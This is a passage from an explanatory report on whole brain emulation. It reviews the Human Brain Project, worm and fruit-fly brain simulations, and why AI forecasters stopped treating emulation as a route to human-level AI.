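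Markram obtained much larger backing in 2013, when the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes, with a promised budget of €1 billion over ten years. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023), he said the project would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Many neuroscientists thought this was far-fetched. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved, doubted that the project would have won its funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

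In 2014, within a year of the project's start, Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut much of its cognitive neuroscience research, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists then signed a protest letter to the European Commission, saying that the project was badly managed and had partly lost its scientific direction. An independent review recommended setting clearer goals and restoring cognitive neuroscience. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the executive committee with a larger body, which ended Markram's control.

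The Human Brain Project continued until September 2023 and received €607 million in total, including €406 million from the EU. Its *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts 3,137 publications. The project's researchers built an atlas of about 200 brain regions and a model scaffold of part of the hippocampus with around 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. They also began a 356-patient trial to test whether personalised brain models can help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures. A platform called EBRAINS makes many of the project's data and tools available to others.

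The project never simulated a whole human brain. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Others blamed a lack of focus.

The failure is only weak evidence about whether emulation is possible, because much of the project had other aims and its leadership changed repeatedly, but it is stronger evidence against Markram's timetable. The project had supercomputers and hundreds of millions of euros, but it lacked a map of a human brain's synapses and recordings of most of its neurons, neither of which more computing could supply.

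### Why nobody has emulated the worm

*C. elegans* seemed to offer a much easier start. White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of work. They listed around 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The map combined parts of five worms. Computing power was not an obstacle either. Schons calculates that a single 1980s chip could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has.

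The worm's wiring map left out most of what a modeller needs. It did not show how strong the synapses were, or even whether each one excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Researchers also had few measurements of how the worm's neurons respond to their inputs. Blue Brain had the opposite problem, because it modelled neurons in detail but had to guess how they were wired.

Early modellers had to fill gaps in their data. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) describes a model released by Hiroshima University in 2004 that responded to virtual pokes on the head. Its builders did not know the neurons' electrical properties, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. A model fitted this way can respond correctly even if its values don't match those of the real neurons.

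OpenWorm, the most ambitious of these efforts, grew out of a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain, which the software engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted on 1 January 2010. He and Stephen Larson, a graduate student in neuroscience, assembled a volunteer group. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project combines model neurons with a soft virtual body that moves through fluid. The model can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the worm's movements do not change what its neurons sense. Only a few of the worm's ion channels have been measured directly, so the modellers had to borrow values from other species.

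In his project Nemaload, David Dalrymple, then at MIT, planned to use light to switch neurons on and off in living worms, thousands of times over, and work out how each neuron affects the others. In 2011 he wrote on LessWrong that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He left the project in 2012.

In 2021 a LessWrong user called niconiconi reviewed both projects in *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* and concluded that neither had produced a simulation with realistic behaviour. niconiconi blamed a lack of money and recording technology, and also noted that the existing models had fixed synapses, whereas real worms can learn, for example, that a certain temperature means food. The post repeats an older proposal for a test, which nobody has passed. It is much like Sandberg and Bostrom's test with trained animals, except that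 it compares two groups of worms taught opposite responses to the same stimulus.

Recording has improved since then but is still far from complete. Recordings that cover half the worm's neurons last only a few minutes and require an immobilised animal. Schons puts the best coverage in a moving worm at less than a third. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Zanichelli and colleagues give a higher figure for moving worms, citing a 2023 experiment that recorded about 150 neurons in the head, or half the worm's total, in 16-minute sessions, but the microscope took fewer than two readings a second.

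### What BAAIWorm can do

The most complete recent model is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It builds on OpenWorm's cell shapes and body, and adds the missing feedback. The simulated worm senses a chemical in its surroundings, its neurons drive 96 muscles, and its movement changes what it senses next. It zigzags towards the chemical's source much as a real worm would. Removing the synapses or the neurons' branches makes the network's activity break down, and the worm moves forward less well.

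The model includes 136 neurons, fewer than half the total. Each has many compartments and up to 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five neurons against electrical recordings of the real cells, and set the parameters of the others by assigning them to groups with similar functions. An optimisation program then searched for synapse strengths that reproduced the correlations in neuron activity seen in calcium imaging. The search allowed values that conflict with what biologists know about each neuron's chemical signals.

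BAAIWorm shows that a detailed network can control a body in a closed loop. It is less convincing as a copy of the mechanisms inside the worm, because many combinations of synaptic strengths could produce similar correlations in neural activity, and the team tested only one kind of behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues add that no worm model yet includes neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act between neurons that share no synapse.

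A purely statistical approach needs far more data than anyone has collected. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If errors kept falling at the same rate as more data was added, predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### Two ways to read the worm's history

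Many people take the worm as proof that wiring is not enough to simulate a brain, and there is direct evidence for this. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses. The wiring also varies, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite studies in which 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections could differ between worms of the same age and sex. The wiring map has still been useful. Cornelia Bargmann, who has studied the worm for decades, said in Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* that it helped researchers learn much of what they know about the worm's rapid behaviours.

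The other reading is that few people seriously tried. OpenWorm relied on volunteers, and Dalrymple's project ended partly for lack of money. One commenter on the LessWrong post compared simulating the worm to landing a rocket on its tail. If a poorly funded laboratory had promised to land one by 1980 and failed, the commenter argued, its failure would have been little evidence of how hard the task was. Asterisk also argues that the early projects came too soon, since bright calcium sensors and sufficiently fast microscopes became available only between about 2013 and 2015.

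The worm is also an awkward animal to start with. Most of its neurons don't fire spikes, so the standard simple models don't apply. Seung points out that its roughly 300 neurons fall into about 100 types, so modellers need a separate description for almost every left-right pair of neurons. Mammals have far more neurons than types of neuron, so one good model could serve for many cells. That would make a mammal's neurons easier to describe relative to the size of its brain, though recording them all at once is much harder.

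Both explanations can be true. The experiments show that the 1986 map could not have been enough by itself, and the small budgets explain why nobody collected the rest of the data. The budget explanation undermines the inference that a human brain must take centuries because a worm has taken 40 years. But it becomes less persuasive the longer good tools exist without anyone producing a working simulation of the worm.

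In Sandberg's 2014 model, computing power was more often than not the last requirement to be met. For the worm, it came first by decades, and the missing requirement was knowledge of how the worm's neurons and synapses behave. If larger brains follow the same pattern, forecasts based on the price of computers will be too early.

A well-funded attempt would help show how much of the delay came from neglect. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating each neuron in the worm and measuring the effect on all the others, to simulate all its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this would take thousands of hours of experiments, and that Haspel's group has not published a budget. If a model built on such data still failed to behave like a worm, neglect would no longer be a good explanation.

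## Why did AI forecasters stop counting emulation as a route?

Most AI forecasters stopped treating emulation as a separate route between about 2014 and 2020, before they moved their dates for human-level AI much earlier. The best explanation is that machine learning also came to allow progress without a theory of intelligence, which had been emulation's appeal.

### Where emulation is missing, and where it survives

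In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom let respondents pick emulation from a list of approaches to human-level AI. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which surveyed machine learning researchers, repeated a version of their question about when human-level AI would arrive, but its published results include nothing about approaches. It did ask how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with less of any one of five inputs: researchers' effort, cheap hardware, training data, funding and new algorithms. Brain science was not on the list. The median answers ranged from 30 percent less progress with half the researcher effort to 50 percent less with half the progress in algorithms.

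The organisers knew about emulation. Katja Grace, who ran the survey with John Salvatier, had led *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion partly about emulation. The survey even used Hanson's method of asking researchers how far their own field had come towards human ability.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put nearly the same questions to 2,778 researchers, and its results don't mention emulation either. Respondents to both surveys estimated when "unaided machines" will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A human emulation could qualify if it ran cheaply enough, so respondents could have allowed for it in their dates, but they were not asked whether they had.

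These surveys can't show that researchers changed their minds about emulation, because they sampled people who publish at machine learning conferences, who may never have favored it. Even in 2012 and 2013, none of the most cited AI authors chose emulation. Forecasts from people who study the risks of advanced AI are better evidence, because emulation once had support among them.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is one of the best-known AI forecasts. Written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, it estimates when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its six hypotheses about how much computing the training would take all start from biology, but none involves copying a brain.

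*AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, also takes a route other than emulation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues describe it in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) as following current AI systems through rapid improvement until they automate AI research. In a later survey, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same group, the AI Futures Project, asked about benchmark scores, revenue and public attention. In the previous year's round, the median forecast for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030.

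In a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues describe four ways of forecasting human-level AI: surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation. They also sort experts into three camps. Some expect larger versions of current systems to be enough, some think deep learning needs new ideas first, and some doubt that even very capable AI would transform the economy quickly. No camp expects emulation to come first. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of today's language models, proposes replacing them with a different kind of neural network.

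Emulation still appears in some forecasts. Epoch AI's comparison of timeline models includes one based on it, and so do some forecasts about consciousness. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 experts on what kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience. The median estimate was 50 percent for machine learning and 15 percent for brain simulation, a category that included emulation. But the experts thought brain simulations were more likely to be capable of experience at all (88 percent, against 70 percent for machine learning), so the 15 percent seems to reflect how late they expect brain simulations to arrive. The survey probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously, and it asked about the first conscious machine, which may not be the first human-level one.

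### From a design to a yardstick

AI forecasters kept using the brain, but for a different purpose. The 2008 roadmap treated it as a design to copy. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses it as evidence of how much computing power is enough for human-level performance, given the right software.

Carlsmith compared four ways of estimating this:

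- Add up the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to do what the brain does.
- Take a part of the brain whose job machines can already approximate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole.
- Use the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit.
- Work from how much information the brain's parts send one another.

Carlsmith relied mostly on the first method, which suggested a requirement of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He warned that the science was far from settled and that his calculations were rough.

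Carlsmith's central figure is a thousandth of the roadmap's figure for a spiking model and a ten-millionth of its figure for an electrophysiological one. This is partly because he was answering an easier question, since a machine that only has to match the brain's performance can use any method that works. The roadmap also assumed that a spiking model would update every connection 1,000 times a second, whereas Cotra, drawing on Carlsmith's work, estimates that a synapse receives between one signal every ten seconds and two a second.

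Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, including Sandberg, Hanson, Dalrymple and Stephen Larson of OpenWorm. So people who had worked on emulation helped produce an estimate that other forecasters could use without assuming emulation would ever happen.

By 2020 the hardware to run such a machine was already cheap. A chip that could do about 10^14 FLOP/s cost around $10,000, so 10^15 FLOP/s cost about $100,000. Earlier futurists, notably Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, had based their forecasts on when computers would match the brain's power. The standard objection was that someone still had to create the software. Emulation would do this by copying a brain, while machine learning does it by training a program, which adjusts its own parameters over a huge number of examples.

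Training takes far more computing than running the finished system. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train. A forecast therefore needs an estimate of the total computing for training, which Cotra set out to provide.

### How to get a date without a scan

The simplest of Cotra's hypotheses is the lifetime anchor. As Epoch AI explains, it assumes that training transformative AI takes as much computing as a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so with Carlsmith's central estimate the total is

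10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, so this is an amount of work rather than a speed. About 320 of the $10,000 chips, costing roughly $3 million at 2020 prices, could do that work in a year if they ran constantly at full speed. Taken literally, the lifetime anchor implies that transformative AI was already affordable in 2020. Nobody built it for anything like that price, so this version was too optimistic.

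Cotra gave more weight to hypotheses based on how neural networks learn. She assumed that the trained system would need about 10^16 operations for each second of human-speed thought, ten times the brain's figure, because the designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain. Her formula for the total is

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α.

F is the number of operations per second of experience, and P is the number of adjustable parameters, which Cotra put at around 3 × 10^14. K and α describe how the amount of training data grows with the size of the network. H, the "horizon", is roughly how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. It might be a second for predicting the next word, or years for running a company. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Depending on its value, her median estimates run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

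Even the lowest of these, 10^31 FLOP, is ten million times the lifetime figure. The less efficient design accounts for a factor of ten, and more experience accounts for the rest. At 10^16 operations a second, 10^31 FLOP is enough for about 32 million years of experience, a million times what a 32-year-old has had.

In 2020, $3 million would buy 10^24 FLOP, one ten-millionth of 10^31. Between Roadrunner and the much more expensive Frontier, the computing a dollar bought grew tenfold every 6.2 years. At that rate, a budget fixed at $3 million would reach 10^31 FLOP in 43 years, in 2063. But developers have been increasing their spending. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, it would grow from 10^24 to 10^31 FLOP in ten years, by 2030. A dollar would then buy only about 40 times as much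 computing as in 2020, so the hardware would cost roughly $750 billion. Cotra's median was about 2050. Later analyses that allowed for faster growth in computing and better algorithms moved the central estimate to around 2030.

This calculation represents the brain as a single number, an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, so a connectome would change the result only if it changed that estimate. The method has serious weaknesses, and Sarma and colleagues point out that it assumes, without demonstrating, that brain-sized computing leads to human-level AI. It still became the most influential model of its kind. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, wrote on his blog Cold Takes that it was the most informative forecast of transformative AI he had found.

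### Progress without understanding

According to the roadmap, emulation had two advantages. Its builders would not need to understand intelligence, and they could estimate how far they had to go. Machine learning offered the first advantage from about 2012 and part of the second by 2020.

Neural network developers choose a general design, supply data and computing power, and let training find the parameters, instead of writing rules for recognising a face or finishing a sentence. Carlsmith calls the result "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". The old argument for emulation was very similar, except that the software would come from a scan rather than from data.

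In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing power increase. Developers could therefore estimate how much lower a larger model's errors would be before they built it. They still could not tell how far they were from human-level AI, because it is unclear how prediction errors relate to general intelligence. Forecasters tried to estimate that distance through comparisons with the brain.

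Machine learning also produced useful products along the way. In July 2020 Cotra cited programs that completed programmers' code and a start-up that McDonald's had bought to automate drive-through orders. She thought networks trained on short tasks, using techniques similar to existing ones, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5 percent of paid work. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in 2022. Revenue and investment from each generation of models helped pay for the next.

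Emulation offers much less than machine learning until it is nearly complete. Partial results can help scientists and doctors, as the Human Brain Project's atlas and epilepsy research show, but they do not give a company increasingly capable digital workers to sell. Half an emulated brain, for example, would not do half of an accountant's work. An emulation project would therefore need patient funding for decades, while machine learning could increasingly pay for itself.

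This explanation accounts for why forecasters kept estimating the brain's computing power but dropped emulation. They still needed the estimate, but no longer needed a way to copy the brain's software. The explanation also fits the reasons Caviola and Saad's respondents gave. Current investment influenced their answers about the first digital mind more than did their intuitions about which systems could be conscious. Some expected near-term spending on machine learning to outweigh everything else.

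Forecasters stopped counting emulation as a route because they could see another way to get powerful AI without first understanding intelligence, which was to train neural networks. The change does not imply that emulation had become harder. Sandberg's 2014 model, with its midpoint of 2064, included no assumption about progress in AI, and later success in training neural networks was no reason to push that date back.

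### Do the dates fit the other explanations?

AI timelines are now short enough to be a good reason to leave emulation out of forecasts, but they shortened too late to explain why forecasters first dropped it. In the 2016 survey, the median answer to the question most like Müller and Bostrom's was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2057. In 2020, when Cotra published her report, the median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus was about 2070. Both dates are within about seven years of Sandberg's 2064 estimate for emulation.

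The comparison is rough because the definitions differ and Sandberg's date leaves out the runs in which emulation never arrives. Still, in 2020 these medians alone were not enough to conclude that AI was certain to come decades earlier than emulation. The large shifts came later. The 50 percent date in AI Impacts' surveys moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023, and by early 2026 the Metaculus median had fallen to about 2033.

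The failures of the big brain projects fit the timing better. The Human Brain Project's public crisis came in 2014 and 2015, just before the first AI Impacts survey. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report on a meeting in Oxford, says the project damaged the credibility of the whole field. It also says neuroscientists remain sceptical of emulation, partly because of past setbacks and partly because they associate it with science fiction. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents also cited the Human Brain Project as a reason to expect emulation to arrive late.

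But those failures should not have changed a careful forecast very much, because Sandberg's model already implied that Markram would miss his deadlines. The failures probably did more harm to emulation's reputation and funding than to the argument that it might arrive around mid-century.

Funding is harder to separate from the main explanation. The Human Brain Project's €607 million was spread over ten years, while Sarma and colleagues report that a handful of technology companies now invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. Companies began spending on that scale only after forecasters had largely moved on from emulation and there was evidence that larger models worked better. The funding then widened the gap by creating far more opportunities for researchers and engineers in machine learning than in brain modelling.

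The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group that published the roadmap, closed in 2024. That was eight years after the first AI Impacts survey, so the closure can't have started the decline. It may have made a revival harder, since Sandberg was still working on emulation there in 2023.

### What emulation's supporters said in 2023

Sandberg chaired the Oxford workshop in May 2023 with Allison Duettmann, the head of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes ambitious technologies. About thirty researchers attended. According to the institute, earlier discussions had assumed that emulation was a long way off and that the date of human-level AI was very uncertain. By 2023 many people expected AI much sooner and worried about its safety, so the participants met to ask whether a concerted effort could speed emulation up. They hoped that software minds copied from humans would be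 easier to trust.

This argument differed from the roadmap's. The organisers proposed changing the order of events, and they recognised that this could work only if human-level AI was not extremely close. They also worried that understanding the brain better might speed up AI instead.

In his talk, Sandberg asked whether emulation and AI were a match made in heaven, a tortoise and a hare, or a case of "Too Little, Too Late?" The published summary does not report whether he chose one. It describes him as encouraged by gradual but significant advances since 2008 and hopeful about cooperation between disciplines, but cautious about problems such as interpreting scans of neural tissue.

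Dalrymple, who had hoped to emulate the worm by 2020, gave a talk called "Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines". He ruled out electron microscopy with the usual membrane stains, among other approaches, and favoured expansion microscopy with fluorescent labels that could reveal the receptors at synapses. He proposed experiments on human brain slices and organoids (small clusters of lab-grown brain tissue) to learn how anatomy relates to activity. AI would then use images of the dead brain to fill in the model's parameters. He acknowledged large obstacles but remained hopeful.

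Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome was even more optimistic and discussed uploading a human within five years. He thought that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, could learn the brain's structure much as they had learned that of language. Another group at the meeting proposed a brain model that would include glia and signals outside synapses, and expected a complete version to take 50 years.

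The available resources were tiny compared with these ambitions. Participants voted for the best projects, and the top three received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. First place went to a survey of imaging methods. According to the report, emulation would probably require a large organisation with a shared goal, which academic careers and short-term grants do little to encourage.

Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, argued that emulated workers would make economic sense only if scanning, imaging and running them cost no more in total than human-level AI. This is a harder test than Sandberg's in 2014, which compared the cost of an emulation with that of a human worker. If trained AI becomes cheaper than people, an emulation that can compete with a person may still have no market.

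Hanson's view had changed least. He told the workshop that an age of emulations could begin in the next century, close to what he had written in *The Age of Em* seven years earlier. In an informal poll at the same meeting, participants estimated whether human-level AI would arrive within 2, 5, 10 or 20 years. Their answers varied, but they increasingly considered the shorter periods plausible.

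## What has running the complete fly connectome shown?

Running the fruit fly's connectome has shown that modellers can use a wiring map to predict which neurons carry signals from the senses to the muscles in some simple behaviours, if they also know which neurons excite their partners and which inhibit them. The worm's 1986 map did not include that information. The fly models still cover only a small part of what a fly does, and none can learn.

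### Three maps of the fly

FlyWire, the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, is named after the online community that assembled it. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, report 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them, all from one female. Davi Bock's team had already cut the brain into thin sections and imaged them with a transmission electron microscope. Neuroscience News' *First Full Brain Map of Adult Fruit Fly Created* reports 21 million images.

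Software aligned the images, traced the neurons and located the synapses. Fly laboratories corrected the tracings of neurons they were interested in, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge then corrected most of the rest, with help from volunteers. This proofreading took about 33 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 28 minutes per neuron, within the range Schons gives for flies. Proofreaders rechecked 826 neurons and changed very little.

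The thinnest branches are less complete. Most incoming synapses sit on fine twigs, and proofreaders left many twigs unattached. As a result, the neurons on both sides are known for only about 42 percent of the roughly 130 million synapses the software detected. But these gaps rarely hide a strong connection altogether, because strongly connected neurons share many synapses.

FlyWire leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. Two maps published in 2026 include the cord. For the first, described in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) cut a female's brain and nerve cord into 7,010 sections and collected them on tape for imaging. A team of 155 proofreaders corrected the tracing over about three and a half years.

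The second map comes from a male. For *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) ran seven microscopes for 13 months. Each microscope shaved a very thin layer off the tissue with an ion beam, then imaged the fresh surface with an electron beam. The voxels measure 8 nanometres in every direction, whereas those in the female brain-and-cord map are 4 nanometres wide and 45 deep. A neural network traced the cells, and correcting them by hand took about 44 person-years. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which accompanied the final version in September 2026, calls this the largest brain map to date. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* gives the final count as 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types.

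| | FlyWire | Female brain and cord | Male brain and cord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of publication | 2024 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Neurons | 139,255 | About 156,000 | About 166,700 |
| Proofreading (person-years) | 33 | 38.6 | 44 |
| Synapses with both neurons identified | About 42% | 18% | 40% |

All three maps took roughly half an hour of proofreading per neuron.

### Turning the map into a model

The most widely used model of the whole fly brain comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They modelled 127,400 neurons from an earlier version of FlyWire. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports that the central brain was complete in that version, but the optic lobes, which process vision, were only about 80 percent finished. The model still includes 91 percent of the neurons in the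 final map, just enough to count as "whole brain" by Zanichelli and colleagues' standard.

Shiu and colleagues modeled every neuron as an identical leaky integrate-and-fire unit, with values taken from earlier work on flies. Each model neuron rests at −52 millivolts (mV) and fires if its voltage reaches −45 mV. It then returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds before it can respond again.

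The strength of each connection is proportional to its number of synapses in the map, so a neuron that makes 100 synapses onto another has ten times the effect of one that makes 10. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits its partners depends on the chemical it releases. An electron microscope doesn't identify these chemicals directly, but synapses that use different ones look slightly different, and other researchers had trained software to tell them apart. Shiu and colleagues assumed that acetylcholine excites and that GABA and glutamate inhibit. They also counted the 7 percent of neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as excitatory, which is crude because these chemicals often adjust how other neurons respond.

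The only number left to choose was the effect of a single synapse. Shiu and colleagues set it at 0.275 mV so that a fairly strong taste of sugar would drive one of the fly's feeding muscles at about 80 percent of its maximum.

The model then follows two equations for each neuron:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T and dg/dt = −g / τ.

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v_rest is its resting value and g is the input it is currently receiving. The voltage responds slowly (T is 20 milliseconds) and the input fades quickly (τ is 5 milliseconds). When an upstream neuron fires, g changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

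w = s × n × 0.275 mV,

where n is the number of synapses and s is +1 for an excitatory neuron or −1 for an inhibitory one.

Suppose neuron A makes 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron C, which is at rest. When A fires once, g jumps by 27.5 mV. Because that input fades before the voltage can catch up, C's voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV, short of the 7 mV it needs to fire. If neuron B also makes 100 excitatory synapses onto C and fires at the same moment as A, the combined rise would be about 8.7 mV, so C fires. If neuron D, which makes 50 inhibitory synapses onto C, fires together with A and B, the rise peaks at about 6.5 mV and C doesn't fire.

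The full model repeats this for every neuron and connection, without any training. To run an experiment, Shiu and colleagues make chosen sensory neurons fire and record which other neurons become active.

### Feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment, so researchers can tell from a fly's movements when MN9 is active. In the model, switching on the sugar-sensing neurons makes MN9 fire. Shiu and colleagues had chosen the strength of a synapse to produce roughly this result, so this result alone is weak evidence for the model. A better test was to shuffle the connection strengths at random. With the real wiring, MN9 responded to sugar in all 100 simulations, but with shuffled wiring it responded in only one of 100.

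In the largest test, Shiu and colleagues used genetic tools and light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the flies' responses with the model's.

| | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. Most neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis, so always predicting "no extension" would already have scored 87 percent. The model's more impressive result was identifying 10 of the 14 types that do work the proboscis, with only one false alarm.

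Some predictions were surprising. One group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, responds to low concentrations of salt, and researchers had suggested that it attracts flies to salty food. The model predicted that these neurons would instead discourage feeding, but would not stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. The model also predicted that sugar and water signals share many neurons and reinforce each other. When Shiu and colleagues silenced the sugar-sensing neurons in thirsty flies, fewer flies extended their proboscis to plain water.

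Grooming was a more independent test, since nobody had adjusted the model to fit it. When something touches a fly's antennae, the fly wipes them with its front legs. Shiu and colleagues activated 147 touch-sensitive neurons in the model, and the activity reached all four types of neuron that earlier experiments had linked to antennal grooming. The model also predicted a difference that would be hard to predict from synapse counts alone. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to one of these types, with 103 and 78 synapses, but in the model only the first group activated it strongly. Recordings from flies confirmed this. The second group also excites three neurons that seem to inhibit the target, which may cancel out its direct effect, though nobody had tested this explanation in flies.

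Shiu and colleagues could check 164 predictions in total, and 91 percent were consistent with experiments. Without the 106 neuron types in the proboscis test, accuracy falls to 84 percent. Most of the predictions are about whether a particular neuron responds, or whether switching it on or off affects a behaviour, so the 91 percent does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour or brain activity the model reproduces.

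The results depend less on the exact strength of synapses than on which ones are inhibitory. Making every synapse 30 percent stronger or weaker reduced accuracy only to between 85 and 88 percent. But glutamate can either excite or inhibit a fly's neurons, and the map does not show which. When Shiu and colleagues assumed that it excites neurons instead of inhibiting them, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the proboscis test rose from 1 to 16 percent.

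### What stayed silent

Most of the modelled neurons stayed inactive in these experiments. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons, less than 0.4 percent. The successful predictions therefore provide evidence about a few pathways but very little about the rest of the brain.

Neurons in the model also don't fire without input, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. This probably explains one of the model's errors. In real flies, activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, apparently because Phantom suppresses another neuron that normally holds the movement back. In the model, that other neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom doesn't make the proboscis extend.

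A second error involved a neuron type called Usnea. Flies need it to respond to sugar, but the model predicted that silencing it would make no difference. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that don't appear in the wiring map and that worm models also leave out. When they disabled a gene that flies need to make neuropeptides, but only in Usnea, the flies responded to sugar as poorly as if Usnea had been silenced.

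Shiu and colleagues also leave out direct electrical connections, differences in neuron shape, and internal states such as hunger. They don't trust the model's exact firing rates, so they interpret only broad differences, such as whether adding a bitter taste reduces the feeding signal.

### Why the visual system needed training

Synapse counts worked well for feeding and grooming, which depend mostly on which neurons are connected. Detecting motion is harder because it depends on timing. To detect motion, a neuron must compare light at one point with light at a neighbouring point a moment earlier, but an electron microscope image doesn't show how quickly neurons respond.

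In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues dealt with this by fixing the wiring and training everything else. They assembled the connections between 64 types of neuron from earlier maps of parts of the optic lobe. The fly's eye is made of repeating units, so they copied this wiring across 721 columns to get a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

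Each connection's strength was its synapse count multiplied by a scale factor that training could adjust. Neurons of the same type had the same properties. This left 734 adjustable numbers: a response speed and a resting voltage for each type of neuron, and a scale factor for each pair of connected types. Without the connectome, the network would have had more than a million.

Lappalainen and colleagues then showed the model clips from an animated film and trained it to work out how each part of the picture was moving. A second, smaller network converted the neurons' activity into an answer. It received only one instant of activity at a time, so the modelled neurons had to detect the motion. The training used no recordings from flies.

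The neurons in the trained models still behaved much like real ones. For 32 types of neuron, biologists already knew whether the neuron responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer. The typical prediction across the models was right for all 32, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the fly's main motion detectors, and predicted that T4 responds to moving bright edges and T5 to dark ones. Lappalainen and colleagues compared the models' predictions with 26 earlier studies and found broad agreement, with a few errors.

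Accurate predictions required both the wiring and the training. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept the wiring but set the model's other parameters at random, it still predicted responses to brighter versus dimmer light well, but predicted responses to the direction of motion badly. When they trained a model using only which types of neuron connect, without the wiring between individual cells, its predictions were also poor.

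Even wiring and task training together did not always determine how a neuron in the model would behave. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task. One kind of T4 neuron responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the models it did the same, in others it responded to downward motion, and in others it had no preferred direction. The correct group did best at the task, but only by a tiny margin, with average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 across the three groups. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a model works in the same way as the brain. A small amount of recording from real neurons can help, though. The models in which this neuron preferred upward motion also had the right behaviour in two other types of neuron that feed into it.

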